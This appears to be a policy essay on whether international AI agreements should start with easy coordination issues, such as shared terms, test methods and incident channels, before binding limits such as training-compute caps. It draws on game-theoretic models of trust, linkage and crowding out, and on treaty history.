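# Should international AI agreements start with the easy issues? Sequencing from shared standards to binding limits

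## Easy and hard agreements, and the case for taking them in order

Governments facing the shared danger of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have to choose what to negotiate first. The modest options are common terms, common test methods and an incident channel, an agreed line through which one government warns another of a serious AI accident or attack. The ambitious option is a development limit, a binding restriction on building more capable AI, such as a cap on the computing power used to train a model. Many proposals start with the modest options. Their supporters expect small agreements to build the trust and institutions that limits will need. Critics expect small agreements to replace limits or delay them until they are too late to help.

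One way to judge how hard an agreement will be is to ask what a state would gain by breaking it while everyone else keeps it. This is a better guide than the subject of the agreement, which students of international relations often use to separate high politics (matters of state survival, above all war and security) from low politics (economic, social and cultural affairs). Tariffs are low politics, but agreements on them can be hard because a country can gain by raising its own tariffs while others keep theirs down. Neither side gains by disconnecting a telephone line between two defence ministries, so that agreement is easier even though it concerns high politics.

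### Two games

Oye (1985) observed in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* that no sovereign exists to enforce agreements between states. In *Coordination and collaboration*, Arthur Stein (1982) identified two situations in which self-interested states would even then do better to decide jointly than separately. The two situations call for different kinds of agreement.

In a coordination problem, states gain by making matching choices, and once their choices match, none gains by switching. Suppose states A and B must each pick a standard for testing AI models. A's laboratories already use standard X, and B's use standard Y. In each cell below, the first number is the outcome's value to A and the second is its value to B.

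| | B uses X | B uses Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses X** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses Y** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Suppose A and B settle on X. B would have preferred Y, but if it now switches alone, its payoff immediately drops from 2 to 0, whatever A does in reply. Stein reserved the word "self-enforcing" for agreements like this, where leaving itself immediately harms the party that leaves, and did not apply it to bargains that hold only because others might retaliate later. Nobody has to police a self-enforcing agreement. Secret cheating is also pointless, because the only reason to leave is to pull the other side over to a different standard, which has to be done in public. Stein's 1990 book *Why Nations Cooperate*, which reprints the article with slight changes, gives as examples the common railway gauge of Western Europe and the use of English in air traffic control.

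In a collaboration problem, all gain from mutual restraint but each gains more by cheating while the others comply. The usual model is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a prosecutor makes the same offer to two bank robbers in separate cells. Whoever confesses while the other keeps silent goes free, two confessions bring early parole for both, and two silences bring token sentences on a firearms charge. Each does better by confessing whatever the other does, so both confess, and both serve longer than if they had kept silent. Two states that are considering a cap on AI training may be in the same position:

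| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. B faces the same payoffs. Left to themselves, both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. A promise alone doesn't change these payoffs, but a penalty can when combined with verification, the means by which parties check that others are keeping an agreement. If checks catch a cheat with probability *p*, and a caught cheat loses *F*, then cheating brings 4 − *pF* on average, compared with 3 for keeping the agreement. The agreement holds only if *pF* is at least 1. For example, the penalty must be at least 2 if the chance of detection is one half, and no penalty is large enough if cheating can't be detected.

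Between states, the penalty for cheating is often the collapse of the agreement. Suppose each state would respond to cheating by racing permanently. A state that cheats then gets 4 per period until the other side notices, and 1 per period afterwards. Let δ be the weight a state gives to the next period's payoff relative to this one's, and *n* the number of periods before discovery. Restraint is at least as good as cheating when δⁿ is at least 1/3. If discovery takes one period, δ must be at least 0.33; if it takes two, 0.58; if it takes five, 0.80. Governments must therefore be much more patient when verification is slow. *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) uses this minimum δ to measure how severe an enforcement problem is.

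Stein doubted that repeated interaction alone would make states cooperate. States can disappear, so they cannot count on an endless series of rounds, and the stakes are often high enough that fear of exploitation pushes them to defect unless they have a formal agreement. His example is SALT, the arms limitation accords between the United States and the Soviet Union. Unlike an agreement on a railway gauge, accords of this type have to define cheating explicitly, make it observable and set out procedures for monitoring.

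Duncan Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, extended the comparison by varying the number of strategies, rounds and players and the distribution of power. He found that the two games have different consequences for an arrangement's stability and adaptability. He offered the coordination game as a complement to the prisoner's dilemma, which scholars had come to treat as the only model of cooperation.

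Depth is a separate property, meaning how far an agreement makes states depart from what they would have done without it. The term comes from *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996). Hard agreements are often deep, but difficulty and depth don't always go together. A country that re-lays its whole rail network to match its neighbours makes a deep change to solve a coordination problem. A training cap set above anything that any developer plans to build is a development limit in form but has no depth.

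### Where AI issues fall

Terminology is at the easy end. If two governments mean the same thing by "frontier model", both avoid confusion, and neither gains by going back to its own definition. Some agreements on terms may not be dilemmas at all, since Stein allowed that a shared standard such as a common calendar may simply reflect interests that agreed from the start. Test methods fit the first table, including its disagreement over which method should prevail. A training cap fits the second, because a state that secretly trains a larger model while its rival stays under the cap may gain a military or commercial lead.

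Incident channels are harder to place. They belong to the confidence-building measures, steps that make military or technical activity more visible or predictable without limiting it. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, describe a military example, the Open Skies Treaty, under which members could fly unarmed aircraft with standardised sensors over each other's territory. (They use Stein's two words in another sense: for them coordination is the pursuit of common goals in parallel, and collaboration is joint work.)

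Keeping a channel open is a coordination problem, but using it honestly may not be. Each government wants to hear about the other's accidents but would often rather keep quiet about its own, because a frank report may reveal what its systems can do and how they fail. Koremenos and colleagues note that states are reluctant to disclose information that could make them more vulnerable. A government that stays silent after an accident is also cheating in a way the other side may never detect. A channel like the one the United States and China have discussed in their AI talks therefore has much in common with a prisoner's dilemma.

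Testing can leak secrets too. Bucknall and colleagues point out that tests of whether a model could help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons involve sensitive security information, which a partner could pick up. Joint infrastructure could hide backdoors, and some safety techniques make models more capable as well as safer. By contrast, in the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation, with the Soviet Union, partly because the early devices were simple enough to explain without compromising weapons secrets. For AI, Bucknall and colleagues find that research on verification and on shared protocols is more suitable for cooperation between rivals. This could help those who want limits later, because limits need verification. But they compare only the risks of cooperating in different areas, not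 the benefits, so their paper does not show that joint verification research would bring a limit closer.

The dispute over whose standard wins can also be worse than in the first table, where the loser gives up one point. If the winner gets 10 and the loser gets 1, a state may well prefer to hold out for years. Stein described how radio changed from one type of problem to the other. International meetings allotted bands to particular uses, and countries then broadcast on whatever frequency they found free, which suited those that had arrived early. Stein called this "coordination for the powerful". As newer states began broadcasting, some came to prefer interference to silence, hoping the other broadcaster would give up, and they demanded planned shares of the frequencies. A test standard that two leading AI powers settle between themselves could run into similar trouble once other states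 want a say in it.

In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) objects to sorting issues into easy and hard ones. He argues that on nearly every issue, states must first bargain over which of many possible deals to adopt and then enforce the one they choose. A training cap needs a number, a method of counting computing power and a rule about exemptions, and states can disagree about all of these before anyone has a chance to cheat. So shared definitions may be easy to agree on only while no cap depends on them, because once one does, the definitions determine who has to stop training.

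In Fearon's model, the longer states expect to deal with each other, the easier a bargain is to enforce, but the harder they fight over its terms, because the terms will bind them for longer. Snidal had seen this possibility but thought the stability of coordination would usually outweigh it. If Fearon is right, a standing forum built on easy issues could make a cap easier to enforce but also delay agreement on it.

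The second table also assumes that each government would most like to race while the other holds back. If both believe that an uncontrolled race would endanger them as well as their rival, each may prefer joint restraint to racing alone. Swapping the 3s and 4s in the table produces what game theorists call an assurance game, in which holding back is the best reply to a partner that holds back. Cooperation then depends on trust, meaning one state's estimate of the probability that another would rather keep an agreement than exploit it. Early agreements might build some of that trust. Much of the dispute about sequencing is over whether AI is this game or the prisoner's dilemma. The question is hard to settle because, as Fearon complains, theories of this type give no guidance on how to assign preferences to states, although most of the result depends on them.

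### The strategy and its three claims

Easy-first sequencing means settling coordination problems first in the expectation that this will make collaboration problems easier to settle later. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) proposes a related strategy. Governments and laboratories would begin with domestic bodies, bilateral arrangements such as those between the United States and Britain, or pilots in single sectors, without waiting for a comprehensive agreement. They would make their procedures compatible but not uniform, and connect them as confidence grows. The paper argues for starting to build the capacity to implement agreements now, citing the International Health Regulations, where that capacity has lagged behind the formal commitments. But its bilateral example involves two allies, and the growth it describes is largely in the number of participants. Moving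 from a shared test to a cap between rivals is a different kind of step, and it depends on three claims.

One is that trust and capacity carry over to hard issues. The two tables give some reason to doubt that trust does. Keeping to a shared test standard suits a state even if it intends to cheat on a cap, so its rival learns little from watching it comply. Capacity looks more promising, because inspectors, instruments and working relationships between officials can serve more than one agreement. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on nuclear verification methods in the Joint Verification Experiment, which Bucknall and colleagues credit with helping to advance arms control. But that was joint work on the hard problem itself, and a common glossary would not obviously have the same effect.

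The strategy also requires that the easy agreement not make the hard one less likely. A modest agreement might relieve the pressure on governments to do more. It might also give away something that negotiators could have traded. Issue linkage means settling two issues as one package so that gains on one offset losses on the other, which is possible only if those gains have not already been granted. Koremenos and colleagues cite the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, which offered peaceful nuclear technology to states that agreed to forgo nuclear weapons. Had the suppliers already promised that technology in a separate agreement, they would have had less to offer.

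Finally, the steps have to fit in the time available. A sequence could build trust without crowding anything out and still fail if AI systems passed the point at which a cap would help before negotiators got to it. Governments could shorten the sequence by negotiating limits alongside the easier issues, but the talks on limits would then begin before the easier talks had built the trust meant to help them.

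### What each kind of evidence can show

Formal models, which derive behaviour from stated preferences and beliefs, can show whether carry-over or crowding out is coherent and under what conditions each would occur, but not whether Washington and Beijing meet those conditions. Controlled experiments are better at identifying cause and effect. If researchers randomly assign groups to start with small or large stakes, they can attribute a later difference in cooperation to the starting point, allowing for chance. But the subjects play for modest sums, with no national security at risk, so the results may not transfer to states.

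Treaty histories involve the right actors and stakes. They are most informative about time, since anyone can count the years between a first easy agreement and a first binding limit. They can't provide a comparison for testing whether easy agreements help later limits (carry-over) or displace them (crowding out), because nobody can observe the Cold War without its early agreements. A general thaw may have produced both an easy agreement and the limits that followed it. When no limits followed, the easy agreement may have blocked them, or they may never have been achievable. Minutes and memoirs can sometimes help rule out some of these explanations, when they record what the negotiators would have accepted instead.

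Statistical studies compare many treaties, but states choose which treaties to sign, and states on good terms are likely to sign more of every kind. Downs and colleagues raised a similar objection to scholars who took high compliance as a sign that treaties need little enforcement: states may comply so well because they wrote treaties that require little of them. A count of later agreements has the same weakness unless it also measures how deep those agreements are.

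AI diplomacy itself provides the most direct evidence, but there is little of it. A few years of summits and talks can show how quickly governments move from one step to the next as the technology advances, and whether they keep their small promises. This record cannot yet show whether trust carries over to a binding limit, because rival governments have not been bound by one.

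## Why trust and capacity might carry over: theories and formal models

An early agreement can help a later one in two ways. Working together can change what states are able or willing to do, because it creates institutions, equipment and groups that benefit from cooperation. It can also change what states believe about each other, because each watches how the other behaves. Scholars of international organisations have written mostly about institutions and interests, and game theorists mostly about beliefs.

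### Mitrany's agencies and Haas's spillover

David Mitrany developed functionalism between the world wars and set it out in *A Working Peace System* (1943). He advised governments to leave sovereignty and security aside and create international agencies, run by experts, for practical tasks such as transport or disease control. He expected that people would come to value the services and that the agencies would multiply and take on more work. He hoped this growing cooperation would lead to peace. His argument assumes that experts already know how to do the tasks and that states won't sabotage the agencies. Neither assumption is safe for AI, where test methods are still immature and a joint test can expose a government's secrets.

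Ernst Haas proposed a political mechanism for the idea in *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), a study of the European Coal and Steel Community. His theory, neofunctionalism, describes spillover, in which cooperation in one field creates pressure or capacity for cooperation in another. Later scholars divided spillover into three kinds.

Functional spillover comes from links between tasks. A common market in steel works badly if railways charge more to carry foreign steel, so governments that want the market to work have a reason to agree on freight rates too. Political spillover comes from firms, unions and officials who start using the joint institutions to get what they want and press for more integration. Cultivated spillover comes from the institutions' own staff, who broker compromises and propose new tasks.

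All three have possible counterparts in AI. Two governments that compare test results may find they need a common way to measure the computing power used to train each model, and a training cap would require the same measurement. Companies that have paid to meet a joint standard may want their competitors bound by it. The staff of a joint secretariat could draft the next agreement before ministers ask for it.

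But Haas was writing about pluralist societies, where interest groups could organise and lobby freely, and about a community whose central authority had powers of its own. The United States and China have no such body between them, and Chinese companies can't lobby as freely as West German steelmakers could. Critics such as Stanley Hoffmann and Andrew Moravcsik argued that even in Europe governments controlled the pace of integration. Haas later doubted the theory too. Functional spillover looks the most promising of the three for rivals, since it needs only a technical link between two tasks.

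Trade economists have built formal models in which one agreement makes the next easier without any change in trust. *Starting Small in Free Trade Agreements* (Onder 2009) reviews several. In Robert Staiger's model, a first tariff cut moves some workers out of protected industries. Some of them lose the skills specific to those industries, so high tariffs become less desirable and governments can sustain a lower one. In Richard Chisik's model, firms invest in serving a particular partner, and because they can't fully reverse the investment, a tariff war becomes more costly. Both mechanisms depend on the first step being hard to undo. In AI, a shared glossary would be easy to abandon, while a joint inspectorate, or data centres rebuilt so that outsiders can meter their use, would be harder to undo.

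### Trust as learning: a worked example

Suppose a trustworthy state prefers mutual restraint to cheating, and an untrustworthy state prefers to cheat while its partner complies. Each state knows only its own preferences and should revise its trust in the other based on what the other does.

State A is considering a training cap with state B and thinks there is a 0.5 chance that B is trustworthy. Compared with having no agreement, A gains 1 if both comply and loses 4 if only A complies. If B would cheat whenever it is untrustworthy, the cap is worth *p* − 4(1 − *p*) to A, where *p* is the probability A assigns to B being trustworthy. This is positive only if *p* is above 0.8. At 0.5 the cap is worth −1.5, so A refuses.

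Now suppose the two states begin with an agreement on terminology. This is a pure coordination problem, so an untrustworthy B would comply as reliably as a trustworthy one. A's estimate therefore stays at 0.5 however long B complies, and the two states are no closer to agreeing on the cap.

Suppose instead that they begin with a small version of the cap at one tenth of the stakes, so that A stands to gain 0.1 or lose 0.4. Suppose also that 90% of untrustworthy states would break it. From A's point of view, the possible outcomes have these probabilities:

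| | B keeps the small agreement | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **B is trustworthy** | 0.50 | 0 |
| **B is untrustworthy** | 0.05 | 0.45 |

If B complies, A's trust rises to 0.50 / 0.55, or 0.91, which is high enough for A to agree to the cap. On its own, the small agreement has an expected value for A of 0.55 × 0.1 − 0.45 × 0.4 = −0.125. A accepts this expected loss to learn more about B before deciding on the cap. A goes on to the cap only if B has complied, and that option is worth 0.50 × 1 − 0.05 × 4 = +0.30. The two steps together are worth about +0.175, compared with zero for doing nothing.

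The result depends on the break rate and on initial trust. If only 70% of untrustworthy states would break the small agreement, compliance raises A's trust to 0.77, and A still refuses the cap. The two steps are worth starting only if the rate is above 80%. A state whose trust begins at 0.2 reaches only 0.71 after one successful test, so it would need another.

The example assumes the 90% rather than deriving it from B's interests. It also assumes that every untrustworthy state cheats at full stakes, that every trustworthy one keeps the small agreement, that A notices any breach and that A doesn't mind waiting. But whatever the numbers, states learn little about who is trustworthy from an agreement that nobody is tempted to break. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's objection to records of high compliance follows the same logic.

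### Why an untrustworthy state might wait

The 90% figure is the weakest part of the example. An untrustworthy state that expects a cap to follow may comply with the small agreement, because cheating on the cap later would bring it ten times as much. If the cap comes next, B gains by breaking the small agreement only if it values the chance to cheat on the cap at less than a tenth of the full gain from doing so. It might if it is very impatient or doubts that the cap will ever come.

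Joel Watson's *Starting small and renegotiation* (1999) models two partners who are each unsure whether the other is trustworthy. They set the stakes jointly, and each decides over time whether to cooperate or betray. They start small and raise the stakes as they learn about each other, so untrustworthy partners reveal themselves early, while there is less to lose. Watson's 2002 companion article covers partners who can commit to a schedule of stakes in advance. *Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson 2022) summarises the two articles as showing that starting small always makes long-term cooperation possible between trustworthy partners, however unlikely each was to be trustworthy at the outset.

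In Hua and Watson's own model, a principal chooses the size of a project in each period, and an agent then cooperates or betrays. Only the agent knows how much it would gain by betraying. Both that gain and the principal's loss are proportional to the size of the project. The principal would like to expose bad agents on small projects and then move quickly to large ones with the agents who remain. But bad agents can foresee a sudden jump in the stakes and would cooperate until it came, so the stakes have to rise gradually.

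This could be slow. An untrustworthy state can cheat now at one tenth of full stakes, or wait *n* periods and cheat at full stakes. If δ is again the weight on the next period's payoff, cheating now is better only if δⁿ is below 0.1. If δ is 0.5, full stakes must be at least four periods away, and if δ is 0.9, at least 22. The required delay is longer in practice, because the state also benefits from cooperation while it waits. If the periods are years, a patient rival could outlast any plausible schedule for AI.

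Patience helps hold an agreement together, but it also makes an untrustworthy state harder to expose. Publicly promising a binding cap after a few years of smaller steps adds to the difficulty, because an untrustworthy government then knows how long it has to behave.

The partners may also be unable to keep to a slow schedule. Once B has passed an early test, both sides may want to skip ahead. If an untrustworthy B expected that from the start, passing the test is weaker evidence that B is trustworthy. Watson therefore looked for schedules that the partners would not want to renegotiate. He found that the stakes can rise faster when both sides are uncertain about each other than when only one is.

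Onder applies similar reasoning to governments. In his model, a home government offers a trade agreement to a foreign government that privately knows how likely it is to come under protectionist pressure. The home government starts with a few goods and adds more as its partner complies. Some partners stay only because they expect further liberalisation, so the relationship breaks down when there are no more goods to add. But a home government that is optimistic enough about its partner prefers to test it at once with a broad agreement, and a more patient home government is more likely to do this. In AI, this would mean proposing a demanding cap early to see who refuses, which saves time but exposes the proposer to a larger loss if it was too optimistic.

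### Low stakes, but not too low

Andrew Kydd's theory of reassurance centres on the size of the first step. The central condition in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) is that trustworthy states must be more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Kydd developed the model further in his 2005 book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*.

Yoder and Haynes (2020) give a two-round numerical version in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*. A trustworthy state gets 2 if both sides cooperate and 1 if it cheats a cooperating partner. For an untrustworthy state, these payoffs are reversed. Either type gets 0 if neither side cooperates and −1 if it cooperates and its partner cheats. The model multiplies first-round payoffs by α, the first round's importance relative to the second.

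To separate the two types completely, the first round must meet two conditions. First, it must matter enough that an untrustworthy state would rather cheat at once than pretend to be trustworthy. Let *t* be initial trust, the same on both sides. An untrustworthy state that cheats at once expects 2α*t*, and its partner then refuses to cooperate in the second round. If it pretends, it expects α(2*t* − 1) in the first round and 2*t* in the second, when it cheats a partner who now trusts it. It therefore cheats at once if α is at least 2*t*. Second, the first round must be small enough that a trustworthy state will risk cooperating. With these payoffs, and with trust below one half, α can be at most 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*). The table shows the range that satisfies both conditions.

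| Initial trust | Lowest first-round stakes (α) | Highest first-round stakes (α) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.50 |

Outside this range, first-round behaviour is less informative. If the stakes are too high, nobody cooperates, and if they are too low, untrustworthy states imitate trustworthy ones at least some of the time. When trust is already fairly high, all the untrustworthy states imitate and then cheat in the second round. Governments that feel comfortable with each other after a few successful small agreements could be in this position.

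Because some range of stakes always works, Kydd concluded that states that genuinely want security can reassure each other "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". Offensive realists, who hold that states must prepare for the worst about each other's intentions, call this a Goldilocks problem and doubt that real negotiators will find stakes that are neither too high nor too low. The table partly supports both views. A workable range exists at every level of trust, but at a trust of 0.05 it is only about a hundredth of the full stakes wide, and no foreign ministry could size a treaty that exactly. In laboratory tests, the mechanism had the predicted effect, but it was weaker than the theory implies.

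The first step in all these models is a small collaboration problem, not a coordination problem such as choosing a common vocabulary or test format. The models therefore support starting with a small step that an untrustworthy government would dislike, such as promptly reporting its own AI accidents or accepting a short, inspected pause at one data centre. They give little support to starting with whatever is easiest to sign.

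Even a well-chosen test is useful only if breaches are detected. If A would notice only half of the breaches in the worked example, a clean record would raise its trust to 0.65, well short of 0.8. Undetected breaches are a particular worry with accident reports.

Another objection is to treating trust as an estimate of one rival's interests. Rathbun argues in *Before Hegemony* that some leaders believe others are generally trustworthy, and that this belief exists before institutions and helps create them. If so, a long series of agreements between two states might result from trust they already had, and starting with the same agreements would do less for governments without it.

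### What an easy agreement can still contribute

Supporters of easy-first sequencing can accept all this and still defend agreements that nobody is tempted to break, because these can reduce the trust a cap requires even if they provide no evidence about motives.

Shared measurements are the best example. A needed trust above 0.8 because it would lose 4 if B cheated. In general, if A gains 1 from mutual restraint and loses *L* when exploited, it needs trust above *L*/(1 + *L*). Suppose that common methods of measuring computing power let A discover cheating sooner and respond, so that its loss falls from 4 to 0.9. The required trust then falls to 0.47, which is below A's original estimate of 0.5, so A accepts the cap. Not every technical agreement would have this effect. A common method for estimating a data centre's computing power from its electricity use might help expose a hidden training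 run, but a format for reporting how well models answer questions would not.

Contacts and habits are harder to put into a model. Officials who have worked on a glossary know whom to call when something goes wrong and how the other side's bureaucracy works. *The Puzzle of Trust in IR* describes a possible effect of this kind in the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. It argues that confidence-building and regular dialogue there foster a "propensity to trust", with member states increasingly trying to give each other the benefit of the doubt. In the models above, giving a rival the benefit of the doubt would be a mistake if the rival had done nothing to earn it. But it could help two trustworthy states that are too suspicious of each other to take a first step.

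Easy agreements can also create domestic supporters, as Haas expected. Testing companies, standards bodies and the officials who run a joint programme have reasons to defend it. But they may care much less about a cap, and some may fear that one would put their programme at risk.

### When states misread each other

The learning models mostly assume that each side sees what the other did. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky 2023) drops this assumption. It defines mistrust as a side's uncertainty about its adversary's preferences or capabilities, misperception as imperfect observation of the adversary's actions, and misunderstanding as uncertainty about what the adversary has seen or how much the adversary trusts that side.

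Their example of misunderstanding is the 2022 visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives. Most Americans thought the visit was consistent with the status quo, but China regarded it as a significant escalation. Both sides knew the visit had taken place, but they lacked a shared understanding of what it meant.

Their basic game has two types of player. A normal player gets 1 from mutual peace, 0 from mutual conflict, −*l* if only the other side is aggressive and *g* (which is less than 1) if only it is aggressive itself. A bad player is always aggressive. If normal players expect each other to be peaceful, each will choose peace only when its trust is at least *l*/(*l* + 1 − *g*). With *l* at 4 and *g* at 0, this threshold is 0.8, as in the worked example. Raising *g* to 0.5 raises it to 0.89. If mistrust is high enough, conflict is certain, even though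 both players may be normal.

Repeating the game makes errors more dangerous. Suppose A keeps its promise but B's analysts mistake a permitted data centre for a prohibited one. B retaliates, and A, which doesn't know about the mistake, sees unprovoked aggression. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that a single such misperception can produce a conflict spiral, an extended period of hostility. A spiral can become permanent or alternate with long periods of peace.

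Acemoglu and Wolitzky disagree with Kydd about how common conflicts between two states that both want security would be. Kydd's one-shot model implies that these conflicts should be a small proportion of all conflicts, especially as information improves. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's repeated game, they can remain fairly likely even as the chance of any one misperception approaches zero. This depends on whether the signals are public or private. If both sides see the same signal, even a wrong one, each knows what the other is reacting to, but if each sees only its own, their beliefs can diverge.

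This is a stronger argument for some easy agreements than the argument about trust. An incident channel lets a government say what it believes it has seen before it retaliates. A jointly run measurement gives both sides the same reading, which better national intelligence does not. Both can be useful without revealing whether the other side is trustworthy, because their purpose is to stop two trustworthy states from provoking each other by accident. But the benefit depends on the channel being open during a crisis and on the messages being believed, and the model can't show that either would happen.

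### Domestic politics as a source of trust

A government can also learn about a rival from the rival's domestic decisions. In Kydd's model, a trustworthy state hesitates to make the first move because its payoff depends on how the other side responds. Many domestic decisions carry much less of this risk. Mikhail Gorbachev released the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov from internal exile in 1986 and loosened controls on speech mainly for domestic reasons, and Washington could do little to exploit either decision. George Shultz, then US secretary of state, later wrote that Sakharov's release had made an impression on some of Gorbachev's harshest sceptics.

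When a state's payoff barely depends on its rival's response, the upper limit on the first step disappears. A trustworthy government no longer has to find the narrow range in the table and can make a large domestic change however little it trusts the other side. But the rival learns something from the change only if a government planning to cheat abroad would be reluctant to make it. A government that required its own AI laboratories to report accidents would gain some safety whatever its rival did, so it might do this even if it intended to cheat on a cap, in which case the rival would learn little. The rival would learn more from a unilateral slowdown, but how much the government loses by slowing down depends heavily on whether the rival slows down too, so the fear of exploitation returns.

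Companies can also make a leader's statements more credible. In the model of *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance*, businesses that expect two governments to cooperate spend money to prepare. A leader who plans to cheat is unwilling to mislead them into wasting that money, so a leader's statement that cooperation is coming is more credible. This works fully only when the preparations cost enough and competition forces companies to make them. For AI, developers would have to reorganise their training plans around a cap before it took effect. A government willing to let them waste that effort could still deceive its rival.

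Hoffman argues in *Building Trust* that governments also want protection from domination by outsiders and from political opponents at home. In his account, trusting relationships emerge in response to agreements that give each government a voice in joint decisions and include concessions that can placate its likely domestic critics. Whether an early AI agreement would help a later cap may therefore depend less on how easy its subject is than on whether it gives both governments a say in how the cap would work and something to offer the developers and defence officials who would oppose it.

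## How an easy agreement can crowd out a hard one: the theory

An early agreement can also use up what a government has to offer, leaving it less able to win over opponents of a cap. This is one of several ways an easy agreement can crowd out a harder one. Each requires particular conditions, so an AI agreement at risk of one may be safe from the others.

### Spending what could have paid for a limit

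Suppose states A and B could use issue linkage to settle an easy issue and a hard one as a single package. The easy issue might be recognising each other's model tests, and the hard one is a training cap that A wants and B does not. The table shows what each state gains or loses compared with having no agreement.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy issue alone** | +1 | +5 |
| **Hard issue alone** | +6 | −3 |
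| **Both as a package** | +7 | +2 |

If A and B negotiate the issues separately, they settle the easy one and B refuses the cap. If A will sign only the package, B accepts, because a net gain of 2 (5 from the easy agreement minus 3 from the cap) is better than nothing. But once A has granted the easy agreement separately, B already has its 5 and would lose 3 by accepting the cap.

B therefore gets 5 instead of 2 if the easy issue comes first, while A gets 1 instead of 7. A government that wants to avoid a cap has a reason to recommend starting with the easy issues, but so does one that sincerely expects them to build trust. Linkage also requires A to hold back an agreement it wants. A's threat to do so is fairly credible here because it would give up only 1. If A stood to gain 5 from the easy issue, B might wait for it to give in.

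A side payment, meaning a transfer of money, technology or anything else B values, can make the separate deals work. The cap is worth 6 to A and leaves B 3 worse off, so any payment between 3 and 6 benefits both. With a payment of 4, A finishes with 3 and B with 6. But A must be able to stop paying if B cheats, and its legislature must be willing to pay a rival. No payment works if B values what it receives at less than half of what A gives up. That could easily happen with advanced chips, since A would count any military use B made of them as a further loss.

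A can also keep its bargaining power by granting the easy benefits for a limited period. If B needs A's consent each year to keep using A's test data, A can make the next renewal conditional on the cap. A common standard gives A less leverage, because leaving it would hurt A too and B knows that.

Easy agreements may also create new things to trade. Fearon cites Robert Keohane's argument that international regimes group issues together, which makes side payments and linkage easier to arrange. If a forum kept producing benefits that B wanted, A could end up with more to offer than it had already given. This form of crowding out is therefore most likely when the first agreement gives B most of what it wants from A.

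### Relieving the pressure

Some governments would accept a demanding limit only under pressure from voters, allies or scientists. If a modest agreement satisfies those people, the pressure drops and the government can refuse the limit. This can happen only if the pressure was strong enough to change the government's decision, the public mistakes a shallow agreement for a real solution, and attention does not return while the danger remains. Surveys can test whether the public makes that mistake.

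At least one senior official has backed an easier proposal to relieve pressure for a harder one. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", a plan for the United States and the Soviet Union to inspect each other from the air. Fearon reports that John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, supported it as a way to divert public and allied pressure for arms control while the United States pursued an arms race in which it was doing well. Dulles wrote in June 1955 that the Soviet bloc's economy could not keep up with the arms race indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up the resulting bargaining power for little in return.

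An early agreement can have the opposite effect if it makes bad news public. Published accident reports might increase demand for a cap, but a confidential incident channel would give voters no new information.

### Weak bodies that keep the mandate

In *Hostage to Norms*, a study of the forest negotiations, the political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov (2005) concluded that states sometimes design "decoy" institutions, which he also calls empty institutions, to preempt governance. On the Ecopolitics Podcast, he described governments pointing to such an institution and saying that they had already established something and needed nothing else. In his account, this neutralises pressure for meaningful policy and legitimises collective inaction.

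Governments can create an empty institution without conspiring to do so. Dimitrov found that a norm in favour of multilateral action keeps governments from abandoning failed environmental initiatives, and so encourages them to create empty institutions. An AI summit that had to end with an announcement could have the same result.

Opponents of a limit can also use a body to obstruct it in a way that a one-off declaration doesn't allow. Once the body has the mandate for AI, they can insist that every proposal for a cap go through it, and if it decides by consensus, any one of them can stop the proposal there. *Change in Global Environmental Politics* (2022) argues that recasting an institution takes a great deal of political and analytical effort, which states make only when they expect others to do the same. Until those expectations converge, the institution drifts, even as the reasons to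 change it mount.

But opponents can use a weak body this way only if supporters of a limit have no other forum. *Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) describes a fragmented international system in which states take their aims to whichever regime suits them best. A United Nations panel with no powers couldn't stop the United States and China from negotiating a limit between themselves. It would be a bigger obstacle for smaller states that wanted to bind the leading developers, because those states would need broad support and have fewer places to seek it.

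### Low standards that become hard to raise

Suppose A and B would each get 4 a year from a strict common test for AI models, 2 from a lax one and 0 from using different tests. They start with the lax test because their laboratories already pass it. If either then switches to the strict test alone, its benefit drops from 2 to 0. If they switch together, each gains 2 a year but must first spend, say, 3 on new equipment and staff. Switching is worthwhile only if the strict test will stay in use for more than 18 months. Companies that built their procedures around the lax test will also lobby to keep it.

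This problem is worse when switching costs more and there is less time left to benefit. AI tests go out of date quickly, so governments may have little time to recover the cost of a better one. But they have to replace outdated tests anyway, and can make the new ones stricter for little extra money. Shaffer and Pollack note that binding agreements can be harder to adapt when circumstances change, so a low standard is probably easier to raise in a voluntary code than in a treaty.

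### A race that moves or gains approval

An agreement that limits one activity can push developers towards others it still allows, much as the 1963 test ban still allowed underground nuclear tests. A cap on the computing power used in training might lead developers to spend more on running models after training, or on algorithms that get better results from the same computing power. They would then want to protect that new investment from any wider limit. A shared glossary can't have this effect because it limits nothing, but a reporting rule could. If developers had to report only training runs above a certain size, some would split a large run into smaller ones.

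This shift in activity crowds out a wider limit only if it makes that limit less likely. It may just make the first agreement ineffective, which could strengthen the case for a wider one if everyone can see the activity moving. The risk of crowding out is greater when the new activity is harder to observe than the old one, because governments may then believe they have dealt with the problem.

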